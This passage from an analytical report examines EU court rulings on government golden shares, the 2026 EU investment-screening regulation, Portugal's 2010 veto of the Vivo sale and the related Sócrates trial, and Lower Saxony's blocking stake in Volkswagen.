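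3. The veto must be proportionate, meaning that it helps to achieve its aim and goes no further than necessary. If a declaration after the transaction would work as well, the government cannot insist on prior approval.
4. Anyone the decision affects must have a legal remedy.

The Court stated its conditions on criteria and remedies for prior-approval schemes, but it looked for much the same protections in Belgium's right to object. A government has to meet all four conditions, so France lost even though it had a good reason for wanting a secure oil supply.

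### Spain and Britain lose in 2003

In *Commission v Spain and Commission v United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Justice examined Spain's 1995 privatisation law, which required official approval for mergers, break-ups and certain asset sales at companies including the five in the case. For the tobacco company Tabacalera and the bank Argentaria, the requirement failed the first condition because their purpose was not to provide public services. The Court accepted that the oil company Repsol, the electricity company Endesa and the telephone company Telefónica raised a genuine security interest. But the law placed no conditions on officials' discretion, and investors could not tell when they would get approval. The scheme was therefore unlawful, even though it was due to last only ten years.

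Spanish companies could apparently challenge a refusal in court, but Spanish law did not give judges precise enough criteria for reviewing it. If a minister may refuse for any reason connected with the national interest, a judge can check little more than whether the minister followed the correct procedure.

In the British case, the government held a golden share in the airport operator BAA that let it veto winding up the company or selling an airport. BAA's articles of association also stopped anyone from acquiring more than 15% of the votes. The Law Gazette's *Golden shares* explains that the Transport Secretary held the share and could transfer it only to another minister. Britain argued that these were private company rules that did not affect access to the market. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument, and Britain had chosen not to offer a public-interest justification.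 The court therefore did not decide whether a carefully drafted veto over airports could have been lawful.

According to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*, the ruling could have ended golden shares in 24 other British companies. If Britain had won, any government could have avoided the treaty by moving its veto from a statute into a company's articles. The litigation over Lower Saxony's blocking stake in Volkswagen also raised the issue of how company law can protect state influence.

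EU law no longer binds Britain, but Royal Mail's golden share would probably fail the four conditions for much the same reasons as the French one. The company needs consent in advance and has no stated criteria for when it will be given. The share's short list of subjects would count in its favour, and the government could argue that the postal service is a public service.

### Slow enforcement and hidden motives

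The Commission first wrote to France about its privatisation rules in May 1998, sued in December 1999 and won in June 2002, eight and a half years after the Elf decree. Oil & Gas Journal's *European Court of Justice criticizes French stake in TotalFinaElf* (2002) reports that by then TotalFina had already bought Elf and France had extended the golden share to the combined company.

The Commission's work continued after it won a case. It closed its proceedings over BAA in October 2004, 17 months after the ruling (European Commission, 2004). In July 2005, more than two years after the judgment against Spain, it was still formally asking Spain to comply (European Commission, 2005). The Commission also had other golden shares to deal with, and Agence Europe's *Commission examines ten "Golden Share" cases* (2002) reported that it would examine ten in light of the French and Portuguese rulings.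 Portugal could still veto a sale by Portugal Telecom in 2010, although it had lost a case over other privatisation rules on 4 June 2002.

Slow enforcement does less to deter a minister, who may have left office by the time the court rules. It also hurts companies, because a buyer may not keep its offer open for four years while the Commission and a government argue.

The Court's approach also does little to establish why a government wants a veto. In April 1999 France told the Commission that it feared a company from outside the EU might take control of Elf, and stressed the importance of keeping Elf's decision-making centre in France. This could reflect concern about oil supplies, a wish to protect a national champion, or both. The judges did not have to decide, because they could strike down the French powers for being too wide. They also did not need to predict how Belgian ministers would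 behave. A Belgian minister could meet every deadline and give a plausible reason about energy supplies, yet object mainly because an election was close.

Courts have a good practical reason to judge the veto power itself rather than the minister's motive for using it. Motives are so hard to prove that courts would seldom act if they waited for proof. Written criteria also leave ministers fewer excuses. A minister who may object only to protect energy supplies can't openly block a sale to save jobs at a head office, and a judge can ask whether the claimed threat to supplies is plausible. But this works only if somebody brings a case, and a company that won consent by promising to keep a factory open has little reason to challenge the minister's right to demand that promise.

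### From golden shares to investment screening

France could give up its Elf golden share when it could rely on investment screening instead, as ECGI noted. By the end of 2025, 26 of the 27 EU member states had screening laws in force, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. Cyprus's law followed on 2 April 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026). A screening law can cover every company in a sector, so it may give a government power over far more companies than its golden shares ever did.

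The treaty also limits investment screening, as a case about a Hungarian quarry showed. Hungary's Minister for Innovation and Technology stopped Xella Magyarország, a maker of concrete building materials, from buying a company that dug gravel, sand and clay. Xella was Hungarian, but its chain of owners ran through companies in Germany, Luxembourg and Bermuda to an Irish citizen. The minister argued that indirect ownership from Bermuda could endanger the supply of raw materials to builders, particularly in the region around the quarry.

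A Hungarian court asked whether EU law allowed this prohibition. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023) held that it did not, based on freedom of establishment, the right of EU companies to set up and run businesses in other member states. The judges called the prohibition a particularly serious restriction on that freedom. They distinguished gravel from oil, telecommunications and energy, where secure supplies can be a fundamental interest of society, and found no genuine and sufficiently serious threat in this purchase.

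*Xella* partly answers the complaint that the Court looks only at how governments draft their powers, because the Court reviewed the reason given for an actual refusal and found it inadequate. That finding meant the judges didn't have to work out whether the minister had a hidden motive, such as favouring another buyer. It would be much harder to catch a minister who had such a motive but gave a stronger official reason.

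### The 2026 screening regulation

The EU's 2019 screening regulation covered investments by companies from outside the EU, so the Court held that it did not apply to Xella. Its replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), also covers purchases by EU subsidiaries that foreign investors control. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) calls this the "Xella fix". The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, and most of it applies from 17 January 2028.

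A deal like Xella's would now come within the regulation if Hungary chose to screen quarries, because of the company in Bermuda, but that wouldn't make a refusal lawful. The regulation's preamble repeats that governments must justify restrictions on grounds of public policy or public security, and refers to the Court's "genuine and sufficiently serious threats". Concern about local gravel supplies would presumably fail again as a justification.

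Several other parts of the European Union regulation resemble the Court's conditions for golden shares. Governments must consider a common list of risks, such as the loss of critical technology, interruptions to essential supplies and foreign access to sensitive data. They must hear the parties before imposing conditions or prohibiting a deal, and the parties must have an effective judicial remedy. A government may prohibit a deal only if it cannot adequately address the risk in another way.

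Ministers still have considerable discretion, and can consider any additional factor they think relevant. The first review must take no more than 45 days, but Wolters Kluwer notes that the in-depth investigation has no deadline. Under the Belgian scheme, by contrast, a minister who did nothing for 21 days lost the right to object. Without a deadline, a buyer whose financing is about to expire may therefore have to abandon a deal even though no minister has formally refused it.

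The regulation also formally allows a government to approve a purchase on conditions, such as changes in the company's governance, limits on the buyer's voting rights, or commitments to supply particular customers. These conditions have to address a security risk, so a minister cannot lawfully ask for new jobs in a marginal constituency. But the permitted conditions include measures to keep a business operating. It may be hard to tell whether a promise to keep a plant open protects essential supplies or the minister's votes, and a buyer in a hurry might agree to it in either case.

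Outsiders will find it hard to check whether electoral concerns influence screening decisions, because the annual reports that national governments must publish contain only aggregated and anonymised data. A researcher could count the deals a country prohibited in an election year but could not learn from the reports which factories or constituencies were involved. The European Parliament had wanted the Commission to have the power to decide cases that affected several countries, which might have reduced the influence of any one government's voters. According to Wolters Kluwer, the final text leaves every decision to national governments, and the Commission can only give a non-binding opinion.

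Under the EU regulation, every member state must require approval before a foreign purchase in certain sectors, including artificial intelligence. According to Wolters Kluwer, the AI category covers general-purpose models suitable for defence or space, as well as models that pose the kind of risk described in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. The regulation also treats a golden share as one possible sign that a foreign government controls an investor.

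The regulation does not allow governments to take golden shares. A member state that wanted a permanent veto over a European AI developer would still have to meet the conditions from 2002, whether or not a foreign buyer was involved. It could argue that the veto protected national security, which remains each member state's responsibility. But a law that let a minister block the developer's decisions simply "in the national interest" would have the same defect as the Elf decree.

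## Portugal's veto of the Vivo sale in 2010

On 30 June 2010 the Portuguese government used a golden share to block the €7.15 billion sale of Vivo, which shareholders in Portugal Telecom (PT) had just approved. Four weeks later it let a similar sale go ahead for about €350 million more. Unlike a veto threatened in private, this one left a public record of the shareholder vote, the government's refusal, and the price before and after. Prosecutors have since accused José Sócrates, the prime minister at the time, of taking bribes connected with PT, which he denies.

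### Five hundred shares in a billion

Portugal created PT in 1994 and privatised it in five stages from 1995. The company's articles divided its capital into 1,025,800,000 ordinary shares and 500 special ones, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release, *La detenzione di «golden shares» nella Portugal Telecom* (2010). By the end, the state held only the 500 special shares.

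Some of PT's most important decisions needed a majority of the votes attached to those 500 shares. These decisions included approving shareholdings above 10% and setting the company's general policy on buying and selling businesses, when that policy had to go to a shareholders' meeting. Any change to the articles needed the same majority, so shareholders could not abolish the state's veto unless the state agreed. Portuguese law allowed the government to create special shares when the national interest required it, but neither the law nor PT's articles set any criteria for using them.

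The European Commission began proceedings against these rights in December 2005, according to its notice *Gouden overheidsaandeel in Portugal Telecom*. The case was still undecided when the government used its veto four and a half years later.

### Telefónica raises its offer

PT and the Spanish company Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a holding company that owned 60% of Vivo, Brazil's leading mobile operator. Telefónica wanted PT's half. Buying it would have given Telefónica a combined telecoms business in Latin America's largest market, according to CIOL's *Portugal blocks Vivo sale, court battle looms*. PT's management resisted the sale. Brazil was PT's only significant foreign market, and the company described selling Vivo as "amputating" its future.

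Telefónica raised its price twice before the shareholders' meeting and once after the veto.

| Date in 2010 | Price for PT's half of Brasilcel | Increase | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | €5.7 billion | | PT's board refused |
| 1 June | €6.5 billion | €0.8 billion (14%) | PT called a shareholder vote |
| 29 June | €7.15 billion | €0.65 billion (10%) | Shareholders accepted; the government vetoed the sale |
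| 28 July | €7.5 billion | €0.35 billion (5%) | PT accepted; the government did not object |

Telefónica also owned about 10% of PT, which gave it a say in whether PT accepted Telefónica's offer. To avoid the appearance of undue influence, it announced in June that it had sold most of this stake. *An Iberian falling out*, an account of the dispute, reports that Portugal's financial regulator nevertheless ruled that Telefónica still controlled the votes.

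The government's first response, within hours of the final offer, was to ask state-owned banks that held PT shares to vote against the sale. But 73.9% of the votes cast on 30 June were in favour, on a turnout of just under 70% of PT's shares, according to Telecompaper's *Portugal govt blocks Vivo sale to Telefonica*. Holders of slightly more than half of all PT's shares therefore backed the sale. Even if Telefónica voted its entire 10% in favour, more than two-thirds of the remaining votes were also in favour.

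The state then used its 500 shares to block the sale. City A.M.'s *Portugal vetoes PT Vivo sale* reports that the veto surprised analysts and that PT's board decided to take legal advice because some points needed clarification.

### The government's reasons

Sócrates said the government was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*), and the government presented Vivo as strategic. France had lost the Elf case over almost the same phrase.

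In court, Portugal gave a much narrower reason for having the special shares, saying they protected the telephone network in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. That argument would not have helped to justify the Vivo veto, because owning part of a Brazilian mobile operator has no obvious effect on whether Portugal's phones work in an emergency.

A better argument for the veto was industrial. Portugal Telecom (PT) and Telefónica both increasingly depended on growth in countries such as Brazil, according to RTTNews' *EU court rules Portuguese government's golden share in Portugal Telecom illegal*. A government could reasonably worry that shareholders would take the cash and leave a smaller company with fewer prospects. It might also value things shareholders would not pay for, such as a large Portuguese company that trained engineers and kept its senior managers in Lisbon. This is the "social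 view" of state control. But whatever the government intended, the veto also protected PT's managers from their shareholders. The managers wanted to keep Vivo, and their positions depended partly on the company's size.

Michel Barnier, the EU's single market commissioner, rejected the government's case the next day. Agence Europe (2010) quotes him as saying that the Commission did not think the veto "can be justified".

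### The judgment of 8 July

The court ruled against Portugal eight days after the veto, in *European Commission v Portuguese Republic* (2010), case C-171/08. The judges accepted that keeping a telephone network running in a crisis could be a matter of public security, but found that Portugal had not explained how the special shares would help. As in the French case, they also objected to the lack of criteria for using the veto.

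According to the judgment, the special shares could deter investors in two ways. A foreign company that bought a large part of PT would not get the influence it had paid for, because the state could overrule it. Investors seeking only a financial return might also stay away, because a refusal by the state could lower the value of their shares. The Vivo veto illustrated the second risk, although the Commission had brought its case years before Telefónica made an offer.

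Connectivity Business News pointed out that the court did not say whether its ruling applied to the veto the government had already used. Portugal had to comply without delay, and the Commission could ask for fines if it did not. But the ruling gave Telefónica no immediate way to complete the purchase. Telefónica had renewed its offer the day before the judgment, with a deadline of 16 July, according to *EU rules against Portugal's use of golden share in Brazil deal*. A lawsuit over the veto would have taken far longer.

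The government knew when the judgment was due. If it expected to lose, it had a reason to use the veto before the golden share became worthless. It still had that opportunity because enforcement had been slow.

### Was the veto a bargaining tool?

After the judgment, the government said it respected the decision but would look for ways to comply that also protected national interests. Some analysts thought this meant it would try to extract concessions from Telefónica, according to City A.M.'s *PT's golden shares ruled illegal by EU*.

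PT agreed to sell on 28 July. Telefónica would pay €7.5 billion, and PT would spend up to about €3.75 billion on a stake of roughly 22% in Oi, another Brazilian telecoms company. The government still had its 500 shares but let the deal proceed.

PT gave up Vivo under both deals, so the government cannot have considered keeping Vivo essential. It may have wanted PT to stay in Brazil. Buying the Oi stake kept PT there in a weaker position, since PT went from being an equal partner in the company that controlled the market leader to holding a minority stake in a rival. The government could also have been holding out for more money. The July deal offered both a higher price and a continued presence in Brazil, so its terms do not show which mattered more.

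The veto worked as a bargaining tool, whether or not the government planned it that way. It resembles conditional consent, because the state agreed after PT changed what it would do with its money. However, no public document shows the government demanding that PT buy Oi shares, and PT's managers had their own reasons for wanting to stay in Brazil. The government also tried to defeat the sale in the shareholder vote, which suggests that it did not simply want a pretext for using the golden share.

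The veto's effect on the price is easy to exaggerate. Telefónica had already added €1.45 billion to its offer before the veto, and the increase afterwards was the smallest of the three. Telefónica might have paid a little more anyway if shareholders had rejected its June offer. But the threat of a veto may have influenced the earlier increases, if Telefónica hoped that a large shareholder majority would make the government reluctant to intervene.

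The government was also risking PT shareholders' money. Suppose PT's half of Brasilcel was worth €5.7 billion to them if no sale took place, the same as Telefónica's opening price. By blocking the June offer, the government gave them a chance to gain another €0.35 billion, but they stood to lose €1.45 billion if Telefónica withdrew. The risk would have been worth taking only if the chance of Telefónica withdrawing was below about 19% (0.35 ÷ 1.80). If the stake was worth more than €5.7 billion to PT, the government could have accepted a higher risk. The shareholders who voted for the sale evidently preferred the certain €7.15 billion.

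### Who gained

Telefónica paid the extra €350 million to PT. All PT shareholders, including those who had voted against the sale, had a claim on that gain in proportion to their holdings. The state's 500 shares entitled it to almost nothing directly, but the state-owned bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos was also a shareholder, as was Banco Espírito Santo (BES), a private bank run by Ricardo Salgado. Salgado's alleged dealings with Sócrates later became part of the criminal case.

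The purchase of the Oi stake gave Oi's existing owners a large investor and let PT's managers keep running an international company. It also gave Sócrates a result he could defend in public, because Portugal had not simply been bought out of Brazil. PT shareholders who wanted cash did less well, since half the sale price went into another Brazilian operator instead of being available to them. They would have been better off only if Oi had turned out to be a good investment.

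Portugal's veto fits Shleifer and Vishny's model only in part. The government could seek a political reward without spending public money, as in the model, but it was not exchanging jobs for votes. Vivo employed few Portuguese voters, and no election was imminent. The reward, if there was one, came from being seen to stand up to a larger Spanish company.

### The end of the golden shares

The state kept its special rights in PT for about a year after the judgment. Later in 2010 the court also ruled against Portugal's golden shares in the electricity company EDP (Gasteen 2010, *Portugal's golden shares in EDP are unlawful*). In May 2011 Portugal agreed to a €78 billion bailout from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, on conditions that included giving up the government's golden shares.

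Sócrates lost the election that June, and Pedro Passos Coelho's new government met the condition. In July PT's shareholders voted to remove the rights attached to the 500 shares, which they could do only because the state no longer objected (Telecompaper, *Portugal Telecom eliminates golden shares*). The court had ruled the rights unlawful, but they were removed quickly only because Portugal urgently needed the lenders' money.

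### PT's later losses

PT came close to collapse within a few years. In 2013 it agreed to merge with Oi. In July 2014 Rioforte, a company in the same family group as BES, failed to repay nearly €900 million that it owed PT, and PT's shareholders had to accept a smaller stake in the merged business. Oi then sold PT's Portuguese operations to the telecoms group Altice in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy protection in 2016.

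The veto probably made the investment in Oi more likely, because the government had shown that it would not accept the sale of Vivo on the June terms. PT's managers might have bought into Oi anyway, since they would have had €7.15 billion and strongly wanted to stay in Brazil. Even if the veto caused the first purchase, PT chose to merge with Oi three years later, when the state no longer had any special rights. The veto may therefore have contributed to PT's exposure to Oi's troubles, but it contributed very little to their eventual size.

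The Rioforte loss came instead from PT's decision to lend its spare cash to a shareholder's group. Sócrates blames his successor for letting this happen. In testimony reported in Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), he said PT had placed just over 30% of its spare cash with BES while he was in office, and more than 90% between 2012 and 2014. He argued that the golden share would have helped his government supervise the company. He gave these figures while defending himself against criminal charges, so they need independent support.

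His argument about the golden share is also doubtful. The veto covered major transactions and changes to the articles, so it seems unlikely to have applied to where PT's finance department kept its cash. Sócrates himself told the judge that this decision belonged to the company's management. A government with a golden share might have asked more questions, but as he pointed out, it could also have asked them through its state-owned bank.

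### The allegations against Sócrates

In October 2017 prosecutors charged 19 people and nine companies in the Operação Marquês case. They accused Sócrates of 31 crimes: three of corruption, 16 of money laundering, nine of forgery and three of tax fraud. The Ministério Público's summary, *Operação Marquês. Acusação*, alleges that Salgado ordered payments to Sócrates through offshore companies belonging to the Espírito Santo group, and that in return Sócrates intervened as prime minister to support Salgado's strategy for PT.

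The prosecutors say that more than €24 million accumulated in Switzerland for Sócrates between 2006 and 2009. The total includes money unrelated to PT, allegedly from the Lena construction group in return for commercial benefits and from the Vale do Lobo resort in connection with loans from Caixa Geral de Depósitos. They also allege that Salgado arranged another payment in 2010 and 2011, disguised as a deposit lost on the purchase of a building in Angola. The timing overlaps with the Vivo dispute, but the summary does not mention Vivo or the golden share, or link the payment to any particular decision about PT.

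According to Lusa, Sócrates testified in July 2025 that the prosecutors believed Salgado had asked him to use the golden share against the sale. He said they were also accusing his government of keeping up a false public position for months while secretly wanting to sell Vivo. Sócrates called the accusation "unfounded" and said the prosecutors were knowingly lying. ECO News' *Operação Marquês* reports that Salgado's lawyer denied that his client committed any crime.

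Sócrates's defence relies partly on a statement that his former finance minister, Fernando Teixeira dos Santos, gave to investigators. According to Sócrates, the minister said that Salgado phoned on the morning of the shareholders' meeting to say he favoured the sale, and that the government could benefit from not using the golden share. The defence asked the court to listen to the statement, but the prosecutors objected and the court refused.

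If the call took place as Sócrates describes it, it counts against the claim that Salgado wanted a veto. It does not disprove it, because a PT shareholder who wanted to sell Vivo could still profit from a short delay that raised the price. But the higher price is not evidence of bribery, because a government could have used the veto to bargain for honest reasons, and every PT shareholder stood to gain from the result. The prosecutors need to prove that Sócrates received the money and that it was connected to his decisions.

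They have also tried to show that Sócrates and Salgado were close. In September 2025 they played recordings in which Sócrates, through his secretary, accepted an invitation to dinner at Salgado's house in April 2014, along with PT's executive chairman. Sócrates maintained that the dinner never happened, according to Lusa. The recordings were made almost four years after the veto, so they are weak evidence of why he used it.

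### The trial in late 2026

The case took almost eight years to go from charges to trial. An investigating judge threw out the corruption charges in 2021, and the Lisbon appeal court restored most of the case in January 2024. The trial began on 3 July 2025 with 21 defendants, 117 alleged crimes and more than 650 witnesses.

Sócrates testified over nine sessions until September 2025, when he asked for a ten-day break. He answered questions about PT but said he needed more time before discussing alleged deliveries of cash, according to RTP's *José Sócrates de volta ao tribunal um ano depois* (2026). His lawyer resigned that November after a dispute with the presiding judge. Sócrates returned to court without a lawyer on 10 September 2026 and said he had faced a "false accusation of corruption" for 12 years, according to Ribeiro's *Um ano depois e sem advogado, Sócrates regressa a tribunal*.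 He has complained to the European Court of Human Rights about his treatment, and Portugal's justice ministry denies violating his rights.

In June 2026 a court ordered the state to pay him €15,000 for maladministration of justice, according to Executive Digest's *Operação Marquês* (2026). The judgment concerned how the state had handled the case and did not clear him of the charges.

More than 16 years after the veto, no court has decided whether anyone paid Sócrates to influence his decisions about PT. In late October 2026, the presiding judge in the main trial refused to end the case against Salgado and scheduled another 78 sessions for 2027, as Godinho (2026) reports in *Juíza recusa extinguir processo a Ricardo Salgado*. Two days later, Rosa and Godinho (2026) reported in *Sócrates. Julgamento do processo principal da Operação Marquês arrisca-se a ser suspenso?* that another judge had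 sent the file from a separate money-laundering case against Sócrates to the main trial, which could lead to the main trial's suspension.

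## Volkswagen: a regional government with a blocking stake

The German state of Lower Saxony holds about 20% of the votes in Volkswagen (VW), and a 1960 federal law makes that enough to block the company's biggest decisions. Unlike Portugal's special shares in PT, Lower Saxony's stake is a real investment that paid it roughly €370 million in dividends for 2024, so the state loses money when VW does badly. But many of the state's voters work in VW's factories, and its premier sits on the board that decides what happens to them.

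### The settlement of 1960

The Nazi regime's labour organisation built VW's main factory at Wolfsburg partly with assets it had taken from trade unions. After the war, the federal government, Lower Saxony and the unions all had some claim to it. *European Court of Justice Rejects European Commission Action against Germany* (2013), a post on Jim Hamilton's blog, describes the Volkswagen Law as a bargain in which workers and unions gave up their claim in return for protection against any large shareholder taking control. The federal and state governments kept 20% each, and private investors bought the rest. Schmid and Buhr note that the proceeds went to a charitable foundation.

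The law contained four protections:

- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned.
- Shareholder decisions that normally need a three-quarters majority needed more than 80%.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which oversees VW's managers.
- Two-thirds of the supervisory board had to approve building or moving a plant.

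Only the 80% rule and the plant rule are still in the law.

### Why 20% is enough

In most German companies, a blocking stake is just over 25% of the shares represented at a meeting. VW's 80% rule lowers that figure to 20%, which is almost exactly what Lower Saxony has. Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, has 53.3% of the votes, Qatar has 17% and everyone else has 9.7%.

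The 80% rule matters because attendance at VW's meetings is high. Porsche SE, Qatar and Lower Saxony together hold 90.3% of the voting shares, so when all three attend, Lower Saxony has at most 22.1% of the votes at the meeting, too few to block under ordinary company law. If the owners of only 75% of the voting shares attended, it would have 26.7% and could block without the rule. To be sure of a veto without the rule, it would have to buy roughly 15 million more shares.

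### Counting votes on a plant

Decisions to close plants normally go to the supervisory board rather than the shareholders' meeting. The board has 20 members. Labour has half the seats and Lower Saxony has two, according to McHugh (2026) in *Volkswagen board approves cutting 50,000 more jobs*. The state's members are the premier, Olaf Lies, and the deputy premier, Julia Willie Hamburg.

Two-thirds of 20 members means 14 votes, so any seven members can stop VW from building or moving a plant. Labour can do this without the state. But the law mentions building and moving plants, not closing them. Lawyers could argue over whether a closure counts as a move if VW transfers the plant's work elsewhere. If a closure doesn't count as a move, an ordinary majority can approve it, and the state's two votes become decisive.

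| Proposal and line-up | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a plant; only labour opposes | 10 | 10 | Blocked, four votes short |
| Close a plant by ordinary majority; only labour opposes | 10 | 10 | Passes on the chair's second vote |
| Close a plant by ordinary majority; the state abstains | 8 | 10 | Blocked |
| Close a plant by ordinary majority; the state joins labour | 8 | 12 | Blocked |

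The chair, who comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote in a tie. Lower Saxony's members can prevent a tie by abstaining, which leaves labour with enough votes to defeat a closure. This may suit a premier who wants to save a plant without a public fight with VW's managers.

### Two judgments and one amendment

The European Commission sued Germany over the law in March 2005, according to *The ECJ, Volkswagen and European Corporate Law* (Zumbansen and Saam). The Commission challenged the voting cap, the 80% rule and the governments' board seats, but not the plant rule. In October 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany on all three (*The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital*, 2007). The judges applied the test from the earlier golden share cases and concluded that the provisions gave public authorities more influence than their investment justified,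 and so made VW less attractive to investors from other countries. Germany argued that the law protected workers, but could not explain why protecting them required a permanently privileged position for the state.

In 2008 Germany amended the law as little as it could, removing the voting cap and the right to appoint board members but keeping the 80% rule. The Commission had objected to the draft before the government sent it to parliament, and EUbusiness' *VW law guide* dates the Commission's first formal warning to June 2008. Lower Saxony also kept its two board seats, because VW's shareholders wrote them into the company's articles in 2009 for as long as the state owns at least 15% of the ordinary shares.

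The Commission sued again and asked for fines, but it lost in October 2013. The judges found that Germany had complied in full with the 2007 judgment, according to the European Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013). They read that judgment as condemning the 80% rule only in combination with the voting cap, so removing the cap was enough.

That reading is generous to Germany. The cap had restricted other investors, but the 80% rule lets Lower Saxony block decisions with a fifth of the votes. The 2013 case concerned only whether Germany had obeyed the first judgment, not whether the 80% rule was itself compatible with EU law. The legal article *Compliance with ECJ judgments vs. compatibility with EU law* (2015) calls the free-movement issues unresolved. A lowered blocking threshold might still break EU law if someone challenged it on its own.

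### Porsche's failed takeover

The sports-car maker Porsche, then a separate company, began buying VW shares in 2005. By April 2008 it held 30.9% and wanted more than half, according to FleishmanHillard's *McCreevy queries revisions to Germany's VW law* (2008). That October it disclosed that it had 42.6% and options covering another 31.5%. It was aiming for 75%, which in most German companies would have let it push through a "domination agreement", a contract that allows one company to give orders to another. Porsche could then have used VW's cash to help repay the money it had borrowed to buy the shares.

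Under the 80% rule, Porsche needed more than 80% of the voting shares, but it would have had only about 80% even if it had bought every one that Lower Saxony didn't own. It also ran up around €10 billion of debt just as banks stopped lending in the financial crisis. Porsche gave up in 2009, and VW later bought its sports-car business.

The law probably stopped Porsche from getting VW's cash, but VW did not stay independent. The Porsche and Piëch families still have more than half of the votes, though they can't overrule Lower Saxony on decisions that need an 80% majority.

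### The December 2024 agreement

In September 2024 VW cancelled a job guarantee that had protected its German workers since 1994, and refused to rule out closing plants. The works council, the employees' elected body, said managers wanted to close at least three. After strikes, VW and the IG Metall union agreed on 20 December that VW would cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030, without compulsory redundancies, and reduce its capacity there by about 734,000 cars a year. No plant would close immediately, but Dresden would stop making cars at the end of 2025 and Osnabrück had no car to build after 2027.

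Lower Saxony was not a party to this agreement, and there is no public record of a board vote in which the state forced managers to back down. But Stephan Weil, the premier at the time, had argued against closures, and managers could work out how the board was likely to vote. The state therefore probably influenced the result, but nobody can measure how much.

VW's Dresden plant made its last car in December 2025, the first time VW had ended car production at a German plant. Dresden is in Saxony, which, unlike Lower Saxony, has no seats on VW's board. The 2024 agreement also moved two electric models from Zwickau, another Saxon plant, to Wolfsburg. Both outcomes fit the suspicion that a regional shareholder protects its own region first. They're weak evidence, though, because Dresden was a small showcase factory that was expensive to run, and Osnabrück, in Lower Saxony, also lost its future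 model.

### Rejected in July, approved in September

On 26 June 2026 the German press reported that VW's chief executive, Oliver Blume, wanted to cut up to 100,000 jobs and close four plants after 2030: Emden and Hanover, both in Lower Saxony, Zwickau, and Audi's Neckarsulm plant. Walsroder Zeitung's *Volkswagen* (2026) describes how state and local politicians responded with Instagram videos insisting that the Lower Saxony plants must stay. Hamburg also publicly opposed closures, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Aufsichtsrätin*.

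The supervisory board rejected the plan on 10 July. ClubAlfa's *Volkswagen, bloccato il piano di Blume* (2026) puts the vote at 12 to 7 but gives no source for the count. Labour and the state together hold 12 seats and the other shareholders hold eight, so one of those eight members presumably didn't vote.

Blume submitted the same plan again. *VW-Umbau* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by late August the board had three rival proposals, from the managers, the works council and Lower Saxony. Labour wanted the managers' savings measures to require the supervisory board's approval, which would have reduced the managers' control over daily business. Lies was looking for a compromise but rejected plant closures and opposed moving the VW brand into a separate company. The brand is currently part of the parent company, which the Volkswagen Law covers, and both the state and the works council feared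 that the move would take the factories out of the law's reach. *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that the state government publicly warned about this.

If the board refused again, the managers planned to call a special shareholders' meeting, which Murphy describes as unprecedented in German industrial history. German company law lets shareholders override a supervisory board's refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast. If the owners of 95% of the voting shares had attended and only Lower Saxony had opposed the plan, the managers would have won about 79% of the vote, enough under the ordinary rule but not under the 80% rule. The Volkswagen Law refers to majorities of the share capital represented, not of votes cast, so it's debatable whether the 80% rule would have applied, and the state could not be sure of winning.

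On 3 September the board unanimously approved a plan. The plan will cut about 50,000 jobs on top of 50,000 cuts already under way, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen approves plan to cut 50,000 more jobs worldwide* (2026). Car production at the four plants is secured only until dates between 2031 and 2034, and VW has until the end of June 2027 to draw up a new production plan for Europe, according to MOZ's *Volkswagen* (2026). VW will also look for other uses for the plants. Lies, who had rejected closures nine days earlier, called the plan "a shared path toward the necessary transformation", as McHugh reports.

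The number of new job cuts and the list of plants matched those in the plan Blume had resubmitted in August. ntv's *VW-Arbeitnehmer geben viel preis* (2026) concluded that Blume had prevailed. The main visible concession was that VW would look for new uses for the plants instead of committing to close them. That may prove valuable if VW finds some. The concession also lets the premier say that he never voted for a closure, and any plant that runs out of work will do so well after the next state election, due in autumn 2027.

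Still, the simplest version of the jobs-for-votes theory would not have predicted this result. Lower Saxony held local elections ten days after the board meeting, and the state government voted for the cuts anyway. The opposition Christian Democrats attacked the decision for prolonging the uncertainty and demanded a clear plan from the government, as ntv's *CDU kritisiert VW-Beschluss* (2026) reports. Lies may have judged that a failing company would eventually lose the government more votes than a shrinking one, or that the managers would win a shareholder vote.

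### Does the stake delay change or make it possible?

Critics say the state and labour together make VW slow to close factories it doesn't need. The evidence for delay is fairly strong. Managers reportedly wanted to close at least three plants in 2024, settled for less, and came back in 2026 with a list of four. By then VW had spare capacity for 500,000 cars a year in Europe, and managers feared losses from 2030 if nothing changed. Opel, a German rival with no state shareholder, closed its Bochum factory in 2014.

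The delay explains only part of VW's trouble. Its deliveries in China fell by almost 26% in the first half of 2026, according to ClubAlfa, and Murphy puts the annual cost of US tariffs at €5 billion. Closing a German plant in 2024 would have prevented neither problem, although VW would have had lower costs when they arose.

Lower Saxony also bears little of the cost of waiting. It has 20% of the votes but only about 12% of the company's capital, because VW also has non-voting shares. If keeping an unneeded plant open costs €100 million a year, the state bears about €12 million of the loss and other investors bear the rest. This is close to Shleifer and Vishny's regulated firm, where politicians influence employment and private shareholders pay for it.

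Defenders answer that VW does change, and that workers accept the changes because they have a say in them. VW agreed to two large rounds of job cuts in under two years, the first without compulsory redundancies. Labour leaders said the September compromise had prevented a "dangerous escalation", according to The Irish Times' *Volkswagen approves plan to cut 50,000 jobs in broad overhaul* (2026). A long strike could easily have done more harm than the eight weeks between the two board votes. But much of this argument supports labour's ten seats, which come from Germany's general law on employee representation and would survive if the state sold its shares.

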